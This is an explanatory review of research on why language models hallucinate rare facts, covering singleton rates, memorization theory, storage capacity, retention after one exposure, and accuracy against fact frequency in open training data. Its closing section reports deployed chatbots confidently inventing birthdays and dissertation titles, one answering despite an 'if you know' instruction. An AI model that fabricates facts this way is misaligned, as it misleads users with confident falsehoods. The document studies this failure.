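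Hallucinations also rose with the singleton rate on the model's own training examples. The theorem about unseen facts doesn't predict this, because the model has seen these examples. Part of the rise may come from how hallucinations are counted, since a wrong answer counts only if it isn't in the training data. If the training data contain several materials with the same elements, the model can answer with the wrong one without it counting as a hallucination, but if they contain only one, every wrong answer with those elements counts.

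Giving gpt-oss-20b more time to reason produced more discoveries but did not change the trend. Singletons from one science did little on their own to improve discovery in the other. Models trained only on DNA found far fewer materials, and the singleton rate of the DNA examples made no difference. When training also included materials, a higher singleton rate among the DNA examples generally helped, though not consistently.

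When Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the second stage for three or five passes over the same examples instead of one, the number of discoveries no longer varied much with the singleton rate. The extra passes left the singleton rate of the original data unchanged but increased calibration error, most of all at high singleton rates. They helped when singletons were scarce, but a single pass worked best when singletons were common.

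The film and biography experiments couldn't detect this drawback of repetition. With invented records, a new statement is almost never true, so a developer loses almost nothing by making the model repeat its training examples. In materials science, some new statements are correct, and training a model to stay closer to its examples may suppress them along with the false ones.

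## Experiments on how many exposures a fact needs

Repetition can make a model reproduce a fact, but a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data, gets no repeats unless a developer adds them. The ideal learner in the 2025 proof stores every birthday after seeing it once, but a real network may train on a person's obituary and still give the wrong birthday. Such failures add to the error rate by an amount that depends on how often people seen once come up again and how often the network gets their birthdays wrong.

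### Why storing singletons pays

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that if the data have a long tail, a learner has to memorize individual examples to get near the lowest possible error rate. Machine learning textbooks tend to treat such memorization as a fault, because a model that fits accidental patterns in its training data may do worse on new data.

His theory is about classification, where a program assigns a label to each item. Birthdays fit, with the person as the item and the date as the label. Someone who appears once in N statements might be so obscure that she will hardly ever come up again, in which case storing her birthday gains almost nothing. But she might also be someone who comes up about once in every N statements, and a learner can't tell which from one mention. In a long-tailed source, people of the second kind account for a good share of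 future questions, so a learner that skips every fact it has seen only once misses many correct answers.

Let τ be the average probability that the next statement concerns a given singleton. Feldman proves that:

expected error rate ≥ lowest possible error rate + τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

His example has 50,000 items, 50,000 training samples and ten equally common labels. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the nth most common item is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the samples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/50,000, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest item. The best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time. A learner that does not fit its singletons is wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

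We can reproduce both figures by multiplying a share of new samples by 90%, the chance that a random guess among ten labels is wrong. The missing mass is about 17%, like the singleton rate, which gives 15%. The roughly 8,500 singletons, at 0.47/50,000 each, make up about 8% of new samples, which gives 7%. With 365 possible dates, nearly every guess is wrong, so the figures for birthdays would be about 17% for unseen people and up to 8% more for people seen once.

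Under a power law with tail index a, people seen once come up about (1 − a) times as often as unseen people. That is half as often when a = 0.5, but only a tenth as often when a = 0.9. Forgetting the people seen once therefore reduces accuracy relatively little when the tail is very long, because most of the rare people who come up next are new.

Feldman defines memorization of an example as the probability that a model gives the example's label after training on all the data, minus the probability after training on the same data without that example. As evidence that limiting memorization lowers accuracy, he cites a privacy-protecting training method that reached 82.7% accuracy on a standard image test, against 92.8% for the same kind of model without the protection. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports later support from experiments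 on images and text, but cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. The theory shows only that a good learner should memorize its singletons, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models do.

### How much a network can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the storage capacity of small models built like GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work.

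They measured knowledge in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice needed to single out a fact. Their data have 67,200 possible birth dates, so one date takes about 16 bits. All the details about one person, apart from the name, take about 47.6 bits.

The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. If we ignore the names, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and about 2 million after 100. Network design made little difference at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 the GPT-2 design stored about 1.3 times as much as the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs.

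A singleton gets one exposure, far below this range, and must also compete with the rest of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of this competition by adding "junk" text. With seven junk tokens for each useful one, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts with 1,000. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Web text is also a mixture, so rare facts in it may take up much less of a model's capacity than the 2-bit figure suggests.

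Other estimates of capacity are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) turns limited capacity into a theory of factual errors. Besides unseen facts, it covers facts that the model observed but stored too imprecisely. A standard formula from information theory shows how such errors arise. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, a network with an error rate of D must store at least this many bits per birthday:

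log₂ 365 − H(D) − D·log₂ 364, where H(D) = −D·log₂ D − (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D)

A network needs 8.5 bits per birthday to make no errors, 7.2 bits to keep errors to 10% and 3.3 bits to keep them to 50%. A network that has room for only 3.3 bits per birthday will get at least half of them wrong, even if it has seen each one a thousand times.

This limit is probably not the main obstacle for a very large model. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters can store 200 billion bits, and the birth dates of 8 billion people take up about 130 billion bits, not counting the names. But the 2-bit figure assumes that the model sees each fact 1,000 times, so we also need to know how much it retains after one exposure.

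### What one exposure leaves behind

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts step by step through training. They took saved copies of OLMo, an open model with public training data, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them with added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time.

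The log probability of the planted facts jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. The first exposure to a passage produced the largest jump. Jumps were larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but no larger in copies that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in copies that had trained on 170 billion.

The model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. The share of the gain it retained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Exact repeats produced a larger initial gain than paraphrases, but that gain generally faded faster, and the remaining improvement was about the same for both by the end of the run.

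Chang and colleagues extend these lines to the point where none of the gain remains. If a fact comes up again before then, the gains accumulate until the model can produce it, but with longer gaps each gain is lost before the next exposure, however long the training lasts. They call the longest gap that lets gains accumulate the learnability threshold, and hypothesize that it explains why models do badly on the long tail. The threshold rests on extrapolation, and they expect it to differ between types of fact. A singleton has no second exposure, so how much the model retains at the end of training depends on the size of the one gain and how much training came after it.

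A gain in log probability can also be too small to affect the answer. If the probability of the right birthday rises from 1 in 365 to 4 in 365, the log probability rises by 1.4. That gain would be easy to see on a chart, but the model would still be wrong about 99% of the time.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted texts throughout the pretraining of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. The planted texts included biographies with nine details each, including a birthday. A random draw decided whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so apart from their frequency, the common and rare biographies differed only by chance. This comes close to testing memorization in Feldman's sense.

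One of their tests measured how well someone could tell a biography in the training data from one that the draw had left out, using the probabilities that the model gave to the text. The figures below are for the 8B model with 500 billion tokens, using the best of four methods at each count:

| Copies in the training data | Chance of ranking an included biography above an excluded one |
|---|---|
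| 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 64 | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the 57% score means a single copy has an effect on the model, though a very small one. The test uses the whole biography rather than the birthday alone. Still, if the model could reliably produce the details of people it had seen once, it would assign those details much higher probabilities than the details of excluded people, and the score should be well above 57%.

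One copy sometimes helps. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, rose for questions whose text had appeared once in training with the answer. This is easier than answering a new question from an obituary, because the test question matched the training text.

The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models that received the planted texts only during part of training. Texts from the first quarter were forgotten by the end, while texts from the last quarter left a stronger memory than the same texts spread over the whole run. A singleton's chance of being remembered therefore depends partly on when it appears in training.

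The 8B model retained more than the 1B model at every number of copies, in line with the larger jumps that Chang and colleagues saw at 7B. But commercial developers increase both model size and training data, which have opposite effects on retention. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the most they used. Their results don't show whether a much larger model trained on that much text would remember a singleton better or worse.

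Newer studies also find that accuracy rises gradually with more exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 would help about as much as going from 1 to 10.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes a test in which Qwen3-8B was further trained on documents about 40 false facts. The model's "belief rate" was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The comparison starts at one document, so some of the 8% might have been there without this training. False facts may also be harder to teach than new ones, since they can conflict with what the model has already learned.

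These are averages, and individual facts vary. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents to pretraining data made models more likely to learn a fact, and removing them made it less likely. But models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals.

### The plateau before recall

A network must learn to look up facts about people before it can use the facts it sees. *How do language models learn facts?* studied this stage in models of about 44 million parameters, using biographies with new wording each time a person appeared.

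At first the models learned only which dates, cities and employers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at about the level of an ideal model with no information about any individual. They began to connect people with their own details only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. This makes sense if a model has to see the same people several times before it has evidence that each person has a fixed birthday.

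During the plateau, the models were developing attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a network uses to predict the next one. To predict a birthday, the network has to use the person's name. The researchers tested this explanation for the plateau by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished its plateau, and the new model had no plateau. They also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, presumably because the frequent ones provided the repetition the model needed.

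Early in training, a network is unlikely to learn a birthday that appears only once, because it has no good way to connect the date with the name. Later, it can use lookup patterns that it developed on better-known people. In real pretraining, training on celebrities' birthdays could therefore make it easier for a model to learn an obscure person's birthday from one document.

Hallucination began at the same point as recall. During the plateau, the models gave unseen people roughly the overall distribution of answers, like the even guesser in the earlier examples. They became overconfident about unseen people only when they started to learn individuals' details, so the ability to recall facts about people seen in training seems to come with false confidence about everyone else.

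When the models were trained further on new people, their accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and the researchers reproduced the collapse in a much simpler network with no attention. They conclude that the new associations were overwriting the old ones. Normal pretraining doesn't switch abruptly to new data as this experiment did, but similar interference might explain why models lose planted facts as they train on other text.

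### Facts a model stores but can't produce

In an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many ways the training text stated each fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), in the part of the series on using stored knowledge, reports an average accuracy of 9.7% for models that had one biography per person. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order, accuracy was over 96.6%. The models with one biography per person could recite the biographies word for word, but neither a larger network nor a different fine-tuning method fixed their low accuracy.

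Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause inside the networks. When the wording of the biographies varied, a person's details were mostly available from the name alone. With only one wording, the network had spread those details over the other words in the biography. It could therefore give the birthday when a prompt repeated the biography, but not when a question contained only the name.

These models had seen the same biography many times, so seeing a fact in only one wording is different from seeing it only once. But a fact that appears only once also has only one wording, so it is subject to this difficulty as well as the risk of fading.

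The 9.7% figure is probably too low for real pretraining, because web text contains question-and-answer pages and many descriptions of well-documented people. Similar data raised accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. When they gave some people several varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. When they added questions and answers about half of the people to the pretraining data, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each.

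The wording still matters in recent models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on a repeated statement, the models often gave answers that were roughly right but failed a strict check, so they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Training on varied examples of the same fact improved strict accuracy on questions that required the models to apply it.

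Calderon and colleagues tried to separate storage from recall in much larger models whose training data are secret. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage up to the point where a fact appeared, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right. They then asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four right.

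GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. But they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered without writing out any reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned first.

Model size mainly affected storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common over the same range because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

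Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

For this model, obscure facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

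The method makes the gap between storage and recall look somewhat larger than it might otherwise. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four, including the reversed questions. A passage of around 100 words could also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is not a singleton, because developers tend to favor Wikipedia in their training data and other sites copy it.

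*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes another test that needs no passage. The test gives the model only the first token of the right answer and checks whether it can produce the rest. A hint can help by narrowing the choices (for example, "May" leaves only 31 of 365 birthdays), so the test also uses wrong first tokens that seemed equally likely beforehand. If only the right token leads to the answer, the model had probably stored the fact.

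### The extra error from once-seen facts

We can now estimate how much retention failures add to the floor. Take the earlier power-law example with a tail index of 0.5, a million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%. Suppose that a model always gives a date, and that it answers correctly about everyone it has seen often enough and guesses about everyone else:

| Exposures the model needs | People it gets wrong | Error rate |
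|---|---|---|
| 1 | unseen only | 20% |
| 2 | unseen or seen once | 30% |
| 3 | unseen or seen up to twice | 37.5% |
| 4 | unseen or seen up to three times | 44% |

People seen once add at most 10 points here. With a tail index of 0.9 and the same singleton rate, they would add at most 2. A real model has no sharp cutoff, but the table shows that a model can also fail to retain facts about people who appear more than once. If a model needs four exposures to retain a fact, more than half of its errors are about people who were in the training data.

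In models of the size that Wei and colleagues trained, a single copy had little effect, which suggests that nearly all of the 10 points would be errors. Four copies also produced a weak result, which suggests substantial errors on people seen two or three times as well, so the total could be twice the floor or more.

The figure for the largest models is less certain. If Gemini-3-Pro did as well on once-seen birthdays as on facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages, it would fail on about 40% of them without reasoning and 21% with it. The 10 points would then shrink to about 4 without reasoning and 2 with it. Facts seen only once are probably harder than facts from those pages, which would raise these numbers. But a single direct question about a birthday is easier than passing all four of Calderon and colleagues' questions, which would lower them.

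Making a model larger can therefore remove part of the extra error, and having it reason before answering can remove some more. A large model that still guesses should make most of its birthday errors about people like the brother, while a small one may make just as many about people like the sister.

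## Fact frequency and accuracy in models with searchable training data

Someone has to search a model's training text to find out whether its errors are mostly about people like the brother or people like the sister. Most companies keep that text secret, but some research groups publish theirs, and researchers have counted how often particular facts appear in it. Most of these studies compare existing models' accuracy on common and rare facts.

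### Counting documents that mention both question and answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) worked out how to count the documents relevant to a question in very large collections of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. To find them, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that records which people, places and things each document mentions. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

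They then tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about famous subjects are simply easier. They counted the documents that mention the subject (Dante), whether or not they also mention the answer (Florence). Accuracy rose with this count overall, but not among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both, so the subject's fame alone doesn't explain the results for those questions. They also looked at how well people answered the Natural Questions items, and people did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents.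 Because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, their scores show that the rare questions aren't badly worded or hard to look up, but not that they are equally easy to answer from memory.

The strongest evidence comes from a retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues, who first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap.

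On questions with few relevant documents, both models did badly and the gap between them was small. The first model was trained on those documents but gained little from them, so it seems to have failed to retain rare facts. But with only 100 questions in each range, a gain of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

The document counts are also least reliable when they are low, which is the range that matters most for singletons. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful but not enough. These errors hardly matter for a question with 10,000 relevant documents. But if the same percentages apply to a question with only one, there is about a two in three chance that the document doesn't give the answer. The lowest counts therefore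 include both facts the model saw once and facts it never saw.

They also discarded every question with a count of zero, because they thought a zero probably meant a linker error. This was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the questions the theorems are about.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" extrapolated from the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. It estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on these questions, almost six million times as many as BLOOM-176B. Gemini-3-Pro is very unlikely to be anywhere near that size, yet without reasoning first it could recall about 60% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from little-visited Wikipedia pages. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but newer models evidently learn more from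 rare text than the BLOOM trend suggested.

### Popularity in place of counts

Counting how often a fact appears in training text is slow, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps the text secret. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Their PopQA test has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. They concluded that larger models mostly get better at popular facts.

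Gemini-3-Pro's 60% suggests that this was a limitation of 2022 models rather than of large models in general. However, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist.

PopQA also shows how much accuracy depends on the type of question. For questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity, probably because a place's name often indicates the country. For questions about color, models often answered "red". A model that knows nothing about the subject will still get some of these questions right by guessing, but it could guess a birthday correctly far less often.

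Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, let the models abstain. They sorted entities (people, films, books and so on) by popularity, measured for example by votes or by the number of recorded facts. The most popular entities that together had a third of the total popularity were the head, the next third the torso and the rest the tail. For films, the tail contained 99.9% of all titles. Sun and colleagues then put about 18,000 questions to 16 models and told them to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident:

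| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40% | 19% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4, unsure or no answer | 36% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), correct | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 2 (70B), wrong | 30% | 39% |
| Llama 2 (70B), unsure or no answer | 54% | 55% |

Both models were less accurate on obscure entities, but GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about them than about popular ones because it abstained much more often. So lower accuracy on rare facts doesn't have to mean more hallucination. When GPT-4 did answer, it was wrong 37% of the time on popular (head) entities and 46% on obscure (tail) ones. LLaMA-33B, a base model, hardly ever abstained and was wrong on 80% of all questions, which is closer to the situation in the theorems.

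These models are three years old, and developers have since changed how readily their assistants abstain, so the table's error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. An entity's popularity is also only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it appears, since a famous film can have details that hardly anyone writes about. Even for the most popular tenth of the head entities, GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly.

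### Accuracy after a single mention

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count facts or entities in the published training text of newer models. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, come closest to testing singletons. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models, and looked for entities whose names appear exactly once in its whole pretraining collection. Another language model wrote a multiple-choice question from a passage about each entity, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. For comparison, they wrote questions about frequent entities and about events after the models' release:

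| Model size | Frequent entities | One mention | One mention, with five example questions in the prompt | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 87% | 54% | 63% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 61% | 64% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 68% | 68% | 44% |

The largest model was wrong on about a third of the questions about entities mentioned once. If its accuracy was at chance on questions whose answers it hadn't learned, it had learned the answers to about 58% of them. If its accuracy on those questions was instead the same as on questions about later events, it had learned about 44%.

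The 32-billion-parameter model outscored the 7-billion-parameter one by 15 points without the example questions, but by only 4 points with them. Part of the apparent benefit of size may therefore have been skill with the test format.

These scores are much better than the planted biographies of Wei and colleagues would suggest, since one copy of a biography left only a faint trace in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the difference probably comes from how Ye and colleagues counted. They searched for exact names, so an entity with one match may also appear under another name, and they acknowledge that their method can miss paraphrases. Multiple-choice questions also offer clues that a plain question about a birthday does not. I'd be wary of reading 68% as the share of singletons that a model of this size retains.

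The questions about later events are also an imperfect sample of unseen facts. Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without the multiple-choice options. This makes it less likely that the models already knew the answers to the remaining questions, but it also removes questions that are easy to guess.

They argue that the models had stored more of the once-mentioned facts than they could produce. Their evidence is that a simple classifier given the 7-billion-parameter model's internal state scored 84% on these entities, while the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. But the classifier was trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so its high score may mean only that the model's internal state differs when it is guessing.

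In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted answers more carefully, using the 97 million web documents that trained nanochat, a family of small open models. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most promising documents, searched them for the answer and had a language model check whether each matching passage answered the question. The string search found an answer for 73.9% of the Natural Questions items, but only 66.2% passed the check.

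The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly at any document count.

Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, Gu and colleagues kept the questions for which they found no answer. A model with 1.9 billion parameters got 0.8% of these right on Natural Questions, compared with 19.6% of the questions whose answers were in the collection. We can use these figures to divide up its failures:

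| | Share of all questions | Model fails on | Failures as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the collection | 66.2% | 80.4% | 53.2% |
| No answer found | 33.8% | 99.2% | 33.5% |

About 61% of the model's failures were therefore on questions whose answers were in the collection. The same calculation gives 69% on SQuAD, another set of questions. This small model failed more often because it had not learned facts in the collection than because the collection lacked them.

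The calculation counts abstentions and correct answers with unexpected wording as failures. It also assumes that the model was trained on the whole collection. If the model was trained on only part of the collection, some of these facts were not in its training data.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia, counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, and fitted one family of curves to the results. In their formula, the chance of choosing the right answer from a list after x mentions is:

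1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α is higher for models that learn more from each mention. Their best model, with 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.12. That gives:

| Sentences with the fact | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

On this curve, a first mention raises accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. The curve is approximate and too low for the most frequently mentioned facts, since the model got 85% right on facts with at least 1,024 mentions. The 12% accuracy at zero mentions could come from educated guesses or from mentions missed in the count.

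Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied 1,197 facts in 12 languages with an earlier OLMo model. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. Mallen and colleagues found a much lower correlation of about 0.4 for GPT-3, but they measured it across individual questions, which vary far more than averages do.

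Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. In English, the best rule predicted a correct answer for facts with at least 108 documents and was right 82% of the time. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well. Frequency predicts accuracy well for groups of facts but much less reliably for a single fact.

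### Why a rising curve doesn't confirm the floor

These curves show that rare facts lead to more errors, but they aren't evidence for the theorem about singletons. The model that reaches the theorem's error floor stores every birthday it has seen, so its accuracy would jump from almost zero for unseen people to 100% for people seen once, and then stay there. The curves instead rise gradually from one mention to thousands, as we'd expect if models need many exposures to retain a fact.

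The floor also depends on how many questions concern unseen facts, which a curve of accuracy against frequency doesn't show. Imagine two training collections that produce the same curve. In one, 20% of future birthday statements are about unseen people, and in the other, none are. The first has a floor of about 20% and the second has none. To tell them apart, we need to know what share of questions concerns facts seen zero times, once, twice, and so on.

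Test sets don't supply this distribution, because their creators choose the questions for other reasons. TriviaQA mostly covers facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, while Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to include many obscure subjects. The same model would have very different error rates on the two test sets even if its chance of answering correctly at each document count were the same on both.

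Other differences between common and rare facts can also affect the curve. For example, a model may favor the names it has seen most often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) proposes that when OLMo 2 compares two countries, it may pick the more frequent one, whichever is correct. If test answers are often frequent names, this bias raises accuracy on common facts even when the model doesn't know them.

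Recall also depends on how people write about a fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, another open model, rose with the frequency of both the entity and the particular name used in the question. Facts about someone might therefore be easier to recall under an often-used married name than under a rarely used maiden name. Famous people also tend to be described in more varied ways, and varied descriptions helped models recall facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Counting how often a fact appears can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

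Counting is also harder when the training data contains several languages, because a fact that appears only once in one language may appear again in another. Liu and colleagues found that the model could answer some questions in Catalan about facts that were rare in Catalan text, mostly because those facts were common in English text.

When a model's training text is secret, researchers sometimes use counts from an open collection instead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) does this for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using counts from Dolma, a collection associated with the OLMo models. This has some justification because Kandpal and colleagues found very similar rankings of the TriviaQA questions across five collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But most of those questions have hundreds of relevant documents. Counts from another collection are of little use for facts that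 appear only once, since a birthday that appears once in Dolma could easily be absent from another model's training data.

### The measurement that is missing

No one seems to have published a direct test of the prediction, which would compare the singleton rate of birthdays, or of any other type of fact, in a real training collection with the error rate of a model trained on it. The 20% that Kalai and colleagues use is an illustration, and the actual rate for birthdays could be much lower or higher. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* builds its theory on this rate but tests it only in training sets made for the purpose.

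The nearest figures are for entities. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a Wikipedia training collection with 7.3 million entities and 115 million hyperlinks to them. About 993,000 of the entities appear to have exactly one link. They make up about 23% of the entities with any links, but their links are only about 0.9% of all links, which is the singleton rate. If links were independent draws, fewer than one in a hundred new links would lead to an entity that had none before. These figures don't give a lower bound on the error rate for birthday questions, because a link to a person doesn't state their birthday and Wikipedia's editors don't choose links at random.

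A direct test could start with an open training dataset, such as the one used for OLMo 2. Researchers would extract every statement of a birthday, match different wordings and names to the right person, remove copied pages and then calculate the singleton rate.

They could check that estimate with a fresh sample of birthday statements from the same kinds of web pages. The share of those statements that are about people missing from the collection would measure the missing mass directly. They could then ask the base model about the people in the sample and sort its wrong answers by how often each person's birthday appeared in training. Ye and colleagues used versions of OLMo 2 that had been trained as assistants, so their results can't replace this test.

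*HALoGEN* (2025) already sorts hallucinations in a similar way, by whether the training data contained the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither. A test of the floor would also need the singleton rate and the questions the model answered correctly.

Miscalibration would be harder to deal with. The 2024 bound compares the model with the true distribution, which Miao and Kearns point out we often can't observe in real applications. The 2025 version needs less information, because researchers could estimate δ from the same fresh sample.

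Suppose such a test found a singleton rate of 20%, a δ close to zero and an error rate of 45%. This result would be consistent with the theorem, but also with a lower bound of 10%, so the breakdown of errors by count would be more informative. If people absent from the collection accounted for about 20 of the 45 points, the estimate from singletons would have worked on real text, and the other 25 points would be errors about birthdays the model had seen.

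## Birthday and similar questions put to deployed assistants

In the best-known trial of a birthday question on a deployed assistant, Kalai and colleagues used the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025 to ask DeepSeek-V3, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

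Two days earlier they had asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web:

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
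| Correct answer | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

(In the plain-language account on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues describe this trial differently, as one widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles.)

DeepSeek-V3 was probably guessing the birthday. A model that picks dates at random would give three different wrong ones about 98% of the time, while a model that gets the date right 60% of the time would miss three times in a row only 6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 also gave a date each time, although the question asked for one only "if you know", so that instruction isn't always enough to make an assistant abstain.

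The answers don't show why the model lacked the date. Kalai's birthday may be missing from its training data, like the brother's in the earlier example, or it may have appeared once or a few times without the model retaining it, like the sister's. Kalai and colleagues don't report how often the date appears online. GPT-4o may also have stored part of a record and made up the rest, since its answer about the dissertation named the right university and was only a year off.

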